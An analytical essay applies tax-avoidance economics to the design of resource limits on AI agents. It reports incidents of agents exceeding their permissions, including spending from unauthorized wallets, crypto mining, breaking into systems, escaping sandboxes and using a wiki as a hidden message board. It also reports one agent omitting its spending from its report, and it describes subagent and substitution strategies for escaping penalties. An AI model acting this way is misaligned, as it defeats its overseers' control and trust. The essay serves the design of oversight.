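A government can add a salary to a bonus because both are in dollars, but an agent's resources, such as an hour of compute and a password, have no common unit. The password may also be useless without the compute. The examples below avoid this problem by measuring everything in units of power and assuming that a rented unit is as useful as an owned one.

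Turner's penalty on changes in what an agent could achieve would avoid the problem differently. Renting a machine can increase an agent's abilities as much as owning one, so switching between the two would not reduce the penalty. Turner has tested the method only in the small grid worlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off.

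A cap is also different from a tax rate. Below the cap, an extra unit costs the agent nothing, and above it the agent can't have the unit at any price. To compare the two, one can ask how strict a penalty would lead the agent to choose the capped amount. Saez and colleagues use a simple formula for how much income people report when the elasticity is constant:

z = z₀ × (1 − t)ᵉ,

where z₀ is what they would report with no tax. For an agent, z is the amount of counted resources it holds. If it would hold 100 units with no penalty and has an elasticity of 1, a 60% penalty would reduce its holdings to 40. If its elasticity is 0.4, the penalty would have to be about 90%. The same cap can therefore be equivalent to a moderate penalty for one agent and a severe one for another.

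### Why the cause of the response matters

In Feldstein's argument, the cause of a fall in reported income doesn't matter, because the lost revenue and the cost to the taxpayer are the same whatever the cause. Neither reason is enough to justify ignoring the cause when an agent responds to a limit. A designer doesn't impose a penalty to raise revenue, and the cost to the taxpayer equals the whole loss only if the response affects nobody else.

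Kopczuk notes that when a response affects others, economists have to measure that effect separately for each kind of response. The reason for limiting an AI agent's power is the effect on others.

Suppose each dollar's worth of compute an agent controls causes an expected 50 cents of harm to other people, the designer sets a 20% penalty, and the agent weighs its options as its user would. The agent will give up compute until losing another dollar's worth would cost the user more than 20 cents of useful work. If it makes do with less compute, the last dollar's worth it gives up costs the user 20 cents and spares other people 50 cents of harm, for a net gain of 30 cents. If it rents the same amount instead, the user still loses 20 cents through higher prices or slower work, but the harm remains, so there is a net loss of 20 cents. Feldstein's formula would give a loss of 20 cents in both cases.

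A tax collector wants the tax base not to respond to the tax, so the ideal elasticity is zero. For the designer of a limit, zero elasticity would mean the limit had failed. The designer wants a large real response and loses only from avoidance, so whether a high elasticity is good depends on which of the two makes up most of it.

A limit can still cause too much real response. An agent with almost no resources would be harmless but useless, so the designer should stop cutting when the next cut would lose work worth as much as the harm it prevents.

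### Carbon taxes and pollution that moves abroad

A corrective tax is a closer comparison than an income tax. It is meant to discourage something harmful, an idea economists trace to Arthur Pigou's work in 1920. A government taxes carbon dioxide to reduce emissions, but companies can respond by moving their factories to countries without the tax. Moving a factory doesn't reduce the harm, because the gas warms the whole planet wherever it comes from.

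*Pollution havens?*, by Schroeder and Stracca, studies national carbon taxes using data from 57 countries between 1991 and 2018. It compares territorial emissions, which come from within a country's borders, with consumption emissions, which add emissions from making the country's imports and subtract those from making its exports. Carbon taxes reduced territorial emissions by about 7% within six years. The estimated effect on consumption emissions was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

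Much of the 7% reduction may have reappeared elsewhere, and a government that looked only at the emissions it taxes would miss this. Schroeder and Stracca found that countries that trade relatively little reduced both kinds of emissions, while those that trade a lot reduced only the territorial kind. This is consistent with pollution moving abroad, but governments choose whether to tax carbon, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. An agent that can't reach the internet or spend money is like a country that trades little, because it has few ways to replace what it gives up.

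Economists measure this movement with the carbon leakage rate, the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) estimated it from changes in energy prices across 38 countries. The results imply that a 10% rise in Germany's energy prices would reduce its own emissions by about 23.8 million tons. Germany would also export less carbon in goods and import slightly more, a combined change of about 5.3 million tons. Misch and Wingender assume that foreign consumers' carbon use stays the same, so other countries would emit those 5.3 million tons instead. Germany's leakage rate is then 5.3/23.8, or about 0.22.

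The average rate across the countries is 0.25, so a cut of 100 tons at home adds 25 tons abroad. The rate is 0.07 for the United States and 0.44 for Luxembourg, because small countries that trade a lot tend to have higher rates. Misch and Wingender point out that interpreting the increase abroad requires knowing how much emissions fell at home. Similarly, a designer who learns that an agent has rented 10 units of compute can't tell how well the limit works without knowing how much compute the agent gave up.

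An average leakage rate of a quarter is much more encouraging than the result of the carbon tax study, and other research doesn't settle the matter. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews studies of markets where companies trade permits to emit carbon. Across 25 modeling studies, leakage averaged 27% but ranged from −8% to 90%. Estimates tended to be about 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of world emissions that the policy covered. This is the carbon version of the idea that a broader tax base reduces avoidance.

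Studies of companies' actual behavior found clear evidence that investment moved away from regulated places, but no significant effect on international trade. This may be because investment responds first. An agent could likewise keep using the machines it has and rent others only when it next needs more, so an early measurement could miss much of the avoidance.

### The replacement rate under a cap

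The counterpart of carbon leakage for an agent is the replacement rate, the amount of uncounted resources it gains for each unit of counted resources it gives up. If r is the replacement rate, then

fall in power = (1 − r) × fall in counted resources.

Suppose an agent owns 100 units of compute and uses nothing else. The designer caps owned compute at 40 units. The agent gives up 60 units, rents 30 from a cloud provider and borrows 25 from another team, which leaves it with 95. Its counted resources have fallen by 60%, but its power has fallen by only 5%. It has replaced 55 of the 60 units it gave up, a replacement rate of 0.92.

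Now suppose the designer applies the cap of 40 to owned and rented compute together. If the agent still borrows 25 units, it has 65 in all. Its power falls by 35%, and the replacement rate is 25/60, or 0.42.

| What the limit counts | Cap | Counted units held | Uncounted units held | Fall in counted resources | Fall in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned compute | 40 | 40 | 55 | 60% | 5% |
| Owned and rented compute | 40 | 40 | 25 | 60% | 35% |
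| Owned and rented compute | 70 | 70 | 25 | 30% | 5% |

Under either measure, capping the agent at 40 units reduces its counted resources from 100 to 40. The designer can't tell from those figures that the second limit restrains the agent seven times as much.

The second limit is stricter as well as broader, because the agent has to fit its rented compute under the same cap. The last row of the table separates the two effects. A cap of 70 on owned and rented compute leaves the agent with 95 units, the same as a cap of 40 on owned compute alone. These two caps restrain the agent equally, although the broader one looks half as effective because it reduces counted resources by 30% rather than 60%.

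These results depend on the agent borrowing no more than before. If it could borrow another 30 units when the designer began counting rentals, it would have 95 units again and the broader measure would have achieved nothing. This happened to some of the offshore wealth that moved into London property.

Breadth (b) is also easy to misjudge in this example, because it depends on everything the agent could use, including resources it has never needed. Before the cap, the agent owned all the compute it used, so a limit on owned compute covered 100% of the resources in use. A designer who concluded from this that b was 1 would expect no avoidance. Governments can judge breadth more easily because some households use the common tax shelters even when rates are low, whereas an agent may show no sign of its shelters until a limit gives it a reason to use them.

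The measured replacement rate also depends on how widely the designer looks for substitutes. *The Impact of Soda Taxes* (Seiler, Tuchman and Yao, 2021) found that after Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, sales of taxed drinks fell by 46% in the city, but only by 22% after counting purchases outside it. A study described in the University of Georgia's *City-based soda pop taxes don't effectively reduce sugar consumption* found that shopping outside the city offset almost 40% of the fall in purchases, and that people replaced another 40% of the lost sugar by buying more sweets and other sugary foods. A researcher who checked only the stores outside Philadelphia would have missed about half of this substitution. Similarly, a designer who counted the agent's 30 rented units but not its 25 borrowed ones would calculate a replacement rate of 0.5 instead of 0.92.

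The replacement rate can be negative. Chen and colleagues describe evidence that companies under the carbon markets in Tokyo and nearby Saitama also reduced emissions at facilities the rules didn't cover, apparently because they applied the same energy savings there. Similarly, an agent that learned to use less memory under a limit on its own machines might also rent less memory. In China's trial carbon markets, by contrast, regulated companies shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies.

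The replacement rate can also be above 1, which means that the limit increases the agent's power. Misch and Wingender mention one economic model in which carbon leakage reaches 130% under some assumptions. For an agent, this could happen if renting involves a fixed cost. An agent with enough machines of its own might never open a cloud account. If a cap makes it open one, it could then easily rent more compute than it gave up.

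The replacement rate also affects how strict a penalty should be. In the earlier example, each dollar's worth of compute causes 50 cents of harm, and the last dollar's worth that leaves the count costs the user 20 cents. With a replacement rate of 0.92, the harm falls by only 4 cents, so the 20% penalty is too strict. With a rate of 0.42, the harm falls by 29 cents and the penalty is too lenient. If h is the harm per dollar's worth and the replacement rate stays constant, the best strictness is

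t = h × (1 − r),

which is about 4% in the first case and 29% in the second. A broader measure therefore justifies a stricter limit, as in the tax model. There, the reason was that redistribution becomes less wasteful. Here, it is that each unit the agent stops holding under the limit removes more of the harm.

### The same problem under a penalty

With a cap, the designer sets the amount of counted resources, and avoidance determines how much power the agent keeps. If the designer instead sets the strictness of a penalty, the agent's response determines the amount of counted resources, and avoidance can make the limit look more effective than it is.

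Suppose the designer raises the penalty from 20% to 36%. The share of each counted unit's value that the agent keeps then falls by 20%, from 0.8 to 0.64. The agent's real elasticity is 0.2, and its avoidance elasticity depends on the measure. With a narrow measure, the avoidance elasticity is 0.8, so the total elasticity is 1 and counted resources fall to 0.8^1 = 0.80 of their previous level. With a broad measure, the avoidance elasticity is 0.2, so the total elasticity is 0.4 and counted resources fall to 0.8^0.4 = 0.915. If the agent couldn't avoid the penalty at all, they would fall to 0.8^0.2 = 0.956, so the real fall is about 4.4% with either measure.

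| Measure | Real elasticity | Avoidance elasticity | Fall in counted resources | Real fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 4.4% |
| Broad | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Broad, with some avoidance becoming real | 0.35 | 0.2 | 11.5% | 7.5% |

The broad measure is better, even though it shows a smaller drop in counted resources. A company that compared the first two limits by that drop would choose the narrow one and believe that it worked more than twice as well. But almost 16 of every 20 units that disappear from the narrow measure have only moved, compared with about 4 of every 8.5 for the broad one. For small changes, the replacement rate is the avoidance elasticity divided by the total elasticity, which gives 0.8 for the narrow measure and 0.5 for the broad one.

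To tell a real fall in resources from avoidance, a designer can look for the missing resources elsewhere, as the researchers did with carbon and soda, or test what the agent can still do. Watching the counted resources more closely won't distinguish the two. If the agent's counted compute has fallen by 20% but it completes the same demanding tasks as quickly as before, it has probably found a substitute or was not using the compute it gave up.

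In the first two rows of the table, the broader measure gives the designer better information but doesn't change how much power the agent has after the penalty rises. This is because the example holds the real elasticity at 0.2. Closing shelters may well increase that elasticity, since an agent that can no longer avoid a penalty by renting has to incur it or make do with less.

Tax theory supports this. Slemrod's *A General Model of the Behavioral Response to Taxation* shows that opportunities for avoidance can weaken the real response to a tax. In the extreme case, the cost of avoidance depends only on how much income a person reports, so they can choose the best amount to report and keep every further dollar untaxed. Apart from income effects, the tax then gives them no reason to work less, however much they value their free time. Similarly, an agent with unlimited access to uncounted compute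 could settle on a convenient amount of counted compute and get the rest elsewhere, so a stricter penalty would hardly affect its total compute.

In Slemrod's model, avoidance can also become cheaper as a person's true income rises, which gives people an extra reason to earn more. The equivalent for an agent would be worrying, because a limit on compute could give the agent a reason to collect access rights if having many of them makes it easier to borrow compute.

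The last row of the table shows what could happen if closing shelters turned some avoidance into a real response. Moving from the narrow measure to the broad one lowers the avoidance elasticity by 0.6. If a quarter of this, 0.15, became a real response, the real elasticity would rise to 0.35 and the real fall would grow from 4.4% to 7.5%. The designer would see counted resources fall by only 11.5%, compared with 20% under the narrow measure, even though the agent had given up considerably more power.

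## Does the argument hold for an AI agent?

The case for applying the tax model to AI agents rests on five premises:

1. Agents respond to a resource limit largely by switching to uncounted resources.
2. The designer can list the substitutes.
3. Someone other than the agent can observe the resources.
4. The cost of switching is stable enough to plan around.
5. Some leakage is tolerable.

If agents rarely switch, a narrow measure is good enough and the tax model adds little. If they do switch but one of the other premises fails, a broader measure may not help.

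### Switching and overreach

Agents do acquire things that nobody gave them. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on a test network, where transactions cost a fee in nearly worthless tokens. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model had neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. After trying and failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 wallets it had no permission to use, found one with enough tokens, and paid the fees from it.

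*Let It Flow* (2025) describes another agent, ROME, which took compute while it was being trained on Alibaba Cloud's servers. It used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine, although no prompt had asked for either.

Agents have also gained access to systems in several cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got around internet restrictions during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes agents gaining administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test the same day, another model found a key left behind by earlier agents and used it to create new administrator credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also used a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a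 private message board.

It is less clear that limits caused this behavior. The ROME agent already had the processors it used for mining, and the mining did not help with its task. A shortage of tokens probably did cause the wallet incident, since an agent with enough tokens would have had little reason to look for more.

Two other cases look somewhat like switching. SiliconANGLE reports that when a moderator of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages, backup pages went up in response. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that noticed a computing resource had disappeared. The model logged in to the same user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. OpenAI could find no good reason for this, so the model may not have been looking for a replacement.

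The other explanation is that agents overreach in pursuit of a task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train agents to be very aggressive about solving problems, or at least convincing people that they have solved them. OpenAI likewise attributes its agents' intrusions to their attempts to complete the cybersecurity tests. An agent with this habit may take whatever looks useful, whether or not there is a limit.

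To separate borrowing caused by a limit from overreach, a researcher would have to give the same agent the same task with and without the limit. Suppose an agent capped at 40 units of owned compute borrows 25 units from another team. If it would have owned 100 units without the cap, it seems to have replaced 25 of the 60 it gave up, a replacement rate of 0.42. But if it borrows 20 units even without the cap, the cap caused only 5 units of borrowing, and the true replacement rate is 5/60, or 0.08. The other 20 units are overreach, which loosening the cap would hardly reduce.

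Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for an AI agent. The largest collection of cases is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It contains 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach and deception. Overreach includes "acquiring or using resources it was not meant to" (METR, 2026), but also breaking out of a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent is supposed to work. The scores don't show whether an agent lacked something it needed.

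The collection can't give a rate either. METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting, and another 21 come from documents Anthropic published about its models. A company that discloses more will contribute more incidents, even if its agents behave no worse.

Collections of incidents also leave out most avoidance. If an agent borrows a password without permission, someone may report it because it broke a rule. But an agent that stays under a cap on owned compute by renting more breaks no rule, so it would probably never appear in such a collection. Almost all the documented cases are therefore closer to tax evasion than to avoidance, although a broader measure works best against avoidance.

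Agents can also respond to a limit by gambling. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their budget runs out. In one example, an assistant earns points when its user is satisfied and loses them when the user is annoyed. A moderate answer earns 7 points on average, while a very detailed one earns 4.5 because it has a 5% chance of losing 100 points.

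Suppose the assistant has 10 points left and one answer to give. It can't lose more than 10, so the average result rises to 9 for the detailed answer but only to 8 for the moderate one. The assistant now does better by giving the riskier, detailed answer, although its user would be better off with the moderate one. A designer who looked only for switching would miss this harm from a tight budget.

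The premise is therefore plausible but untested. Agents can find substitutes and sometimes do, particularly when a task requires something they lack. We don't know how much of their response to an ordinary cap consists of switching.

### Listing the substitutes

A designer can broaden a measure only by adding resources that someone has thought of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about what happens when a goal leaves something out.

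In the model, a person cares about L features of the world, and U is how well off the person is. U rises with every feature, but the features can't all increase at once. A robot receives a goal that mentions only J of the features, where J is less than L, and pursues it as far as possible.

The authors illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system's goal mentions only revenue and engagement, and that it starts with 1 unit of each and 7 units each of diversity and well-being:

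| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point for the designers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first everyone gains, because the system improves the two features that were scarce. But it continues past the best point, because as long as any diversity is left, it can raise its score by trading some for a little more revenue.

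By the theorem, the robot will eventually push the person's U below any level, however low, if two conditions hold. First, moving the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states in which U is at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Second, at least one feature that the goal omits must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result holds whichever J features the designer chose and however the robot pursues them.

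A resource limit fits this model if the features are the agent's *lack* of compute, lack of money and lack of access rights. The agent needs some total amount of resources for its task, so it can hold less of one only by holding more of another. A penalty on owned compute therefore gives it a reason to hold more money and access rights.

But an agent can lower its penalty only until it owns no compute, whereas the robot in the theorem can keep improving the features in its goal without end. This limit helps the designer because, if the task needs 100 units of compute, the penalty gives the agent a reason to replace at most 100.

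The second condition also suggests that an incomplete list can be useful, as long as the agent could get little from the resources missing from it. If those resources add up to 5 units, the agent can replace at most 5 of the units it gives up.

That amount is hard to estimate. A designer listing the ways agents could communicate would be unlikely to think of a dormant German wiki, and the key that earlier agents left behind didn't exist until they created it. A tax authority can learn about new shelters from the advisers who sell them, but agents don't need to advertise the workarounds they find.

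Later research treats the omitted-features problem as part of a wider one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once someone optimizes for it, and to economic models in which an employer can observe only part of what a worker does. Other researchers have studied how the gap between a measure and its intended goal changes as the pressure to optimize increases. This is relevant to how strict a penalty should be, because a harsher penalty gives an agent more reason to search for whatever the list omits.

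### The subagent problem

Turner's penalty applies to changes in what an agent could achieve. It measures ability rather than resources, so it seems to make the list unnecessary. But the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that an agent could escape this penalty by building a subagent.

In Armstrong's example, an agent on a small grid is eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty if an action changes how quickly it could get there. The agent builds a subagent from nearby parts and programs it to keep out of the way if the first agent heads for the button, and otherwise to do anything. Throughout construction, the first agent could still reach the button exactly as fast as before, so its penalty is zero.

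After creating a subagent, the first agent does nothing. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, so it stays at zero however much power the subagent acquires.

To use a subagent this way, the first agent has to give up some control over it. If the first agent could order the subagent to press the button, the subagent's abilities would count as its own. But an agent whose only goal is to complete its task may not need that control.

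Comparing the world instead with one in which the agent had never acted helps only partly. In Armstrong's analysis, a penalty on losing ability still works under this comparison, but the agent can escape most of a penalty on gaining ability, which is the penalty needed to limit its power.

One proposed solution is to include a goal whose score would change as soon as a subagent existed. Stuart Armstrong, in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replies that this requires a general way to recognize a subagent, which may be impossible. The penalty for building a subagent would also have to be larger than the penalty for not building one. The post *In theory* argues that it could easily be smaller, because a clever subagent can adjust the measured quantities so precisely that building one may be the best way to reduce the penalty.

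A resource limit is easier to apply because it doesn't require recognizing every possible subagent. It requires records of who started each program and who paid for it. Docker's shared allowance works this way for subagents that run on Docker's tools. If an agent starts ten helpers, the limit covers all ten, whether or not they count as agents.

Work done by outside agents is harder to cover, because "anything another agent would do for it" is too broad to be a useful entry on a list. A list can therefore cover the substitutes fairly well for an agent that works only on its owner's machines, but much less well for one that can use the open internet.

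### Who can see what the agent uses

Third-party reporting nearly eliminated tax evasion on the Danish income it covered, and cloud providers and banks keep similar records of what agents use. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not the training results, first revealed ROME's mining. Outsiders can also help, as the wiki's moderator did.

METR's findings are also encouraging. None of the agents in its 44 incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But 25 of the incidents involved some deception as well as overreach, and in 5 the agent's efforts could have fooled a user who looked more closely. A user who relied on the agent's own account would have missed things that were in the logs.

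This evidence is limited because a list of known incidents can't include any that an agent successfully hid. METR acknowledges that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or didn't report.

A record also helps enforce a limit only if someone reads it in time. The model that used someone else's wallet left the spending out of its final report. Its internal logs contained a full account, but OpenAI discovered the spending only three months later, in an audit of earlier runs. The discovery could still help improve the next limit, but it came far too late to enforce the existing one. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which now covers all model activity and immediately alerts security staff if a model goes online without permission.

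Someone then has to connect the record to the agent. When the firewall reported suspicious traffic, the ROME team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. They identified the agent only after comparing the alert times with their records of its activity. A Danish employer's report names the employee, but a cloud provider's bill usually names an account that many people and programs may share.

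According to OpenAI's guide for developers, when its monitoring flags a problem, OpenAI alerts the company running the agent, which can use the request number to find the work in its own records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends information that developers and deployers should keep for investigators. In both cases, the provider and the deployer each hold part of the evidence.

Even perfect records of this kind mostly show what an agent has used, but its power also includes access rights it hasn't used. For example, a copied password that the agent never enters does not appear on any bill. The premise therefore holds best for money and compute, and least well for access.

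### How fast a measure ages

Danish employees responded to taxes about as weakly in 2022 as in 1980, but agents change much faster. OpenAI's account of its long-running model compares it with earlier models. The model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI told it to post the results only to an internal channel. The competition's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models couldn't find a way out of the sandbox and gave up on that part of the task.

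In the same sandbox, one generation of models went without the forbidden access, but the next found a way to get it. A designer who had measured the replacement rate on the older models would have estimated it to be zero.

METR's research on time horizons suggests how often this might happen. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold in a year.

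Suppose a designer lists every substitute that an agent could obtain with a day of skilled work. If the trend continues and applies to this kind of work, a year later the agent could obtain substitutes that take ten days. The old measure may still work well if there are few of these, but it could become almost useless if there are many. The trend doesn't show how many there are, and METR measures ability rather than willingness to get around limits.

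An outdated estimate can also lead the designer to choose the wrong strictness. In the earlier example, the best penalty was 29% at a replacement rate of 0.42 but only 4% at 0.92. If the rate rose from 0.42 to 0.92 without the designer noticing, the penalty would stay at 29%. The user would then bear most of the burden of a strict limit and get almost none of the safety.

However, the designer decides when the agent changes. A company can refuse to install a new model until it has tested the limit again, whereas a government can't stop taxpayers from hiring better accountants. Between upgrades, the model usually stays the same, even if its tools and surroundings change. How hard it is to switch needs to stay stable only until the next test.

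Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their model, a person revises a robot's goal at regular intervals, each time including the features that matter most at that moment. Every step makes the person better off as long as some features matter more than others, the robot wastes nothing, and it can't change the world too much between revisions. They add that the robot must not interfere with the person's ability to revise the goal.

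Testing before each upgrade won't catch everything. OpenAI's existing tests missed the behavior that appeared only when employees used the long-running model. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. A designer who wants to keep a measure up to date will probably have to do the same, starting with limited use where a mistake does little damage.

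### When leakage matters

A tax can be worth having even if people avoid a quarter of it. Whether the same is true of a limit on an AI agent's power depends on how the harm grows with that power.

Suppose the agent that owns 100 units of compute before any cap can cause two kinds of harm. Each unit it uses slows down other people's work, at a cost of 50 cents. It can also run an independent copy of itself that nobody controls, but only if it has at least 60 units. The agent can always borrow 25 units, and it also rents 30 if the limit doesn't cover rented compute.

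| Limit | Total units held | Cost of slower work | Can it run a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $50.00 | Yes |
| Cap of 40 on owned compute | 95 | $47.50 | Yes |
| Cap of 40 on owned and rented compute | 65 | $32.50 | Yes |
| Cap of 30 on owned and rented compute | 55 | $27.50 | No |

For the slower work, every improvement in the limit helps, and leakage only reduces the limit's value. For the copy, counting rented compute under the same cap has no benefit until the cap is also lowered by another 10 units, which provides the full benefit.

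Leakage can still be tolerable if the designer knows how large it can be. If the agent can borrow at most 25 units, any cap below 35 keeps it under the threshold. The designer needs to know the largest amount the agent could add, whereas a tax authority can usually work with an average. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and 10 of them can borrow 50 units instead of 25. The average rises only to 25.25, but under the cap of 30, those 10 agents have 80 units each, which is enough for each to run a copy.

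Agents might also pool their resources. Two agents with 55 units each are both below the threshold, but together they have 110. A cap on each agent separately would not prevent this, so the cap has to apply to any group that can share resources.

The threshold may be unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units. Each unit removed then lowers an agent's chance of being able to run a copy by one percentage point, so cutting the agent from 95 units to 65 lowers that chance from 95% to 65%. A limit that the agent can partly avoid is again better than none, but a 65% chance of losing control of an agent is still unacceptable, and the designer may not get a second attempt.

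The tax model's tolerance of leakage, then, carries over well to gradual harms. When a harm begins at a threshold, a broader measure is useful mainly if it sets a firm limit on what remains uncounted.

### Training agents to accept limits

Tax policy has to take people's preferences largely as they are, but AI developers can try to change how an agent tends to behave. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct under which its models should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

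In the model of consumers and tax bases, training an agent to be less inclined to work around limits would correspond to lowering σ, the readiness to substitute one good for another. With a 30% tax on 60% of spending, reducing σ from 2 to 0.5 lowers the elasticity slightly more than extending the tax to 90% of spending does. If agents were like these consumers, training could sometimes accomplish more than making the limits much broader. It could also reduce the use of substitutes the designer had not thought of.

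Some evidence suggests that training helps. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the long-running model to remember them better, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI also tested new safeguards by replaying some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity.

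But a disposition is only as reliable as the agent's judgment about when it applies. The model that used someone else's wallet considered whether it had permission, and decided the spending was acceptable because the wallet's password was public and the tokens had no cash value. An agent trained to fail at a task rather than break a rule could make the same mistake by persuading itself that no rule applied.

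A disposition to obey rules also does little to prevent avoidance, since an agent that rents compute under a cap on owned compute has obeyed the rule. To prevent this, the agent would have to respect the limit's purpose, not only its wording. Anthropic's guidance that Claude should not gather more resources than a task needs comes closer to this.

The training that could teach agents restraint also rewards them for finishing their tasks. If 80,000 Hours is right that this reward makes agents aggressive, a developer who adds a rule about accepting failure is partly working against the rest of the training. Governments don't have this problem, because they can't train taxpayers at all.

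### Forbidding whatever is not granted

An income tax applies only to what the law includes. A designer can reverse this default for an AI agent by forbidding it to use any resource without explicit permission, an approach known as default denial. No democratic government could do the same to its citizens, because they would need permission for every purchase the tax didn't cover.

Default denial turns avoidance into evasion. If the rules permit an agent to use 40 units of owned compute and nothing else, renting compute breaks the rules instead of getting around them. The designer doesn't have to anticipate workarounds such as renting or German wikis.

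A list of permissions also makes the designer's mistakes easier to find. If a penalty omits a resource by accident, the agent can switch to that resource without penalty, and nobody may notice. The user quickly finds out about a missing permission because the agent can't finish its task. A list of what a task needs is also usually much shorter than a list of everything the agent could substitute for a penalized resource.

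Someone still has to enforce default denial. In the wallet case, the model had no permission to spend tokens, much as it would under such a rule, but it spent them anyway. After the incident, OpenAI added protections to keep models from connecting to the internet during similar tests, and these don't depend on the model's agreement. But technical barriers can also fail, as the sandbox did after an hour.

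Default denial rules out little when a permission is broad. An agent that may browse the web can use any site that accepts its messages, and one that may run code can do whatever its machine allows. ROME's developers had given it processors for training, and it used some of them for mining. To forbid this, the permission would have had to name the purpose as well as the processors. Default denial can replace much of the work of listing substitutes when an agent's tools are narrow, but if the agent has a browser and a programming environment, the designer still has to measure what it does with them.

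## What a broad measure costs and how broad it should be

A broader measure leaves an agent fewer ways around a limit, but someone has to record and value every extra resource it counts. It may also penalize the agent for using resources that a task requires, or discourage uses that benefit other people. Governments face similar problems when they broaden a tax base.

### The work of counting

Yitzhaki and Wilson weighed the waste that a broader tax base prevents against the cost of administering it. In their models, each taxed good has its own fixed administrative cost. Gauthier (2013) explains in *Optimal tax base with administrative fixed costs* that the tax office may need a minimum number of staff for each kind of good, because without them evasion and the black market would leave no revenue. The government must therefore either pay the whole cost or leave the good untaxed.

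Using British data, Gauthier finds that a government should tax a category of goods only if this raises at least ten times the fixed cost of administering it. The revenue has to be so much larger than the cost because most of it is a transfer from taxpayers to the government, and society benefits only from the waste that the broader base prevents. In the example of the household that lost a deduction, the government collected 30 cents more but the net gain was 5 cents, so administration had to cost less than a sixth of the revenue for the change to be worthwhile.

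A limit on an agent raises no revenue, so this rule doesn't carry over. Counting another resource is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the record-keeping and lost work. As with a tax, much of the cost is fixed. To count rented compute, a company has to connect the limit to a cloud provider's usage records and match each charge to an agent. If each year this costs $20,000 and prevents $50 of harm per agent, it is worthwhile only for a company with more than 400 agents.

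Valuing resources may be harder than recording them, because access rights have no market price. A wrong value can create a shelter inside the measure. Suppose a designer counts a database password as 5 units when it is as useful to the agent as 20 units of compute. Under a cap of 40 units on all resources, the agent could hold four passwords, counted as 20 units, plus 20 units of compute. Its power would be 4 × 20 + 20 = 100 units, the same as with no cap, even though the cap covers every resource. If the designer counted each password as 50 units, the agent could never hold one, and any task that needed a database would fail.

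Claude Code's permission rules avoid this problem by controlling access without assigning it a number. A designer could use a numerical limit for compute and money, and separate permissions for passwords.

### Lost production

In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that a government should avoid taxes that distort how businesses produce things. It can tax profits, because the choice that earns a business the most before the tax also earns it the most afterward. But it shouldn't tax turnover, which is total sales with no deduction for costs, because such a tax can make a sale unprofitable even when the buyer values the product at more than it costs to make.

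The proof assumes that nobody evades tax. In practice, businesses can evade a profit tax by inventing costs, which would not help them under a turnover tax. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, model the choice between the two. A business with sales y and reported costs c pays

t × (y − d × c),

where d is the share of costs that it can deduct. This is a profit tax if d is 1 and a turnover tax if d is 0. Inventing a dollar of costs saves the business t × d, so a lower d gives it less reason to lie. But the effective tax on producing more is

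t × (1 − d) / (1 − t × d),

which rises from zero under a profit tax to t under a turnover tax.

If small lies cost the business almost nothing, the best tax is somewhere between a profit tax and a turnover tax. Disallowing deductions for a few costs under a profit tax reduces evasion and barely affects production, since the sales the business gives up were hardly profitable. Allowing a few deductions under a turnover tax helps production and leads to very little evasion.

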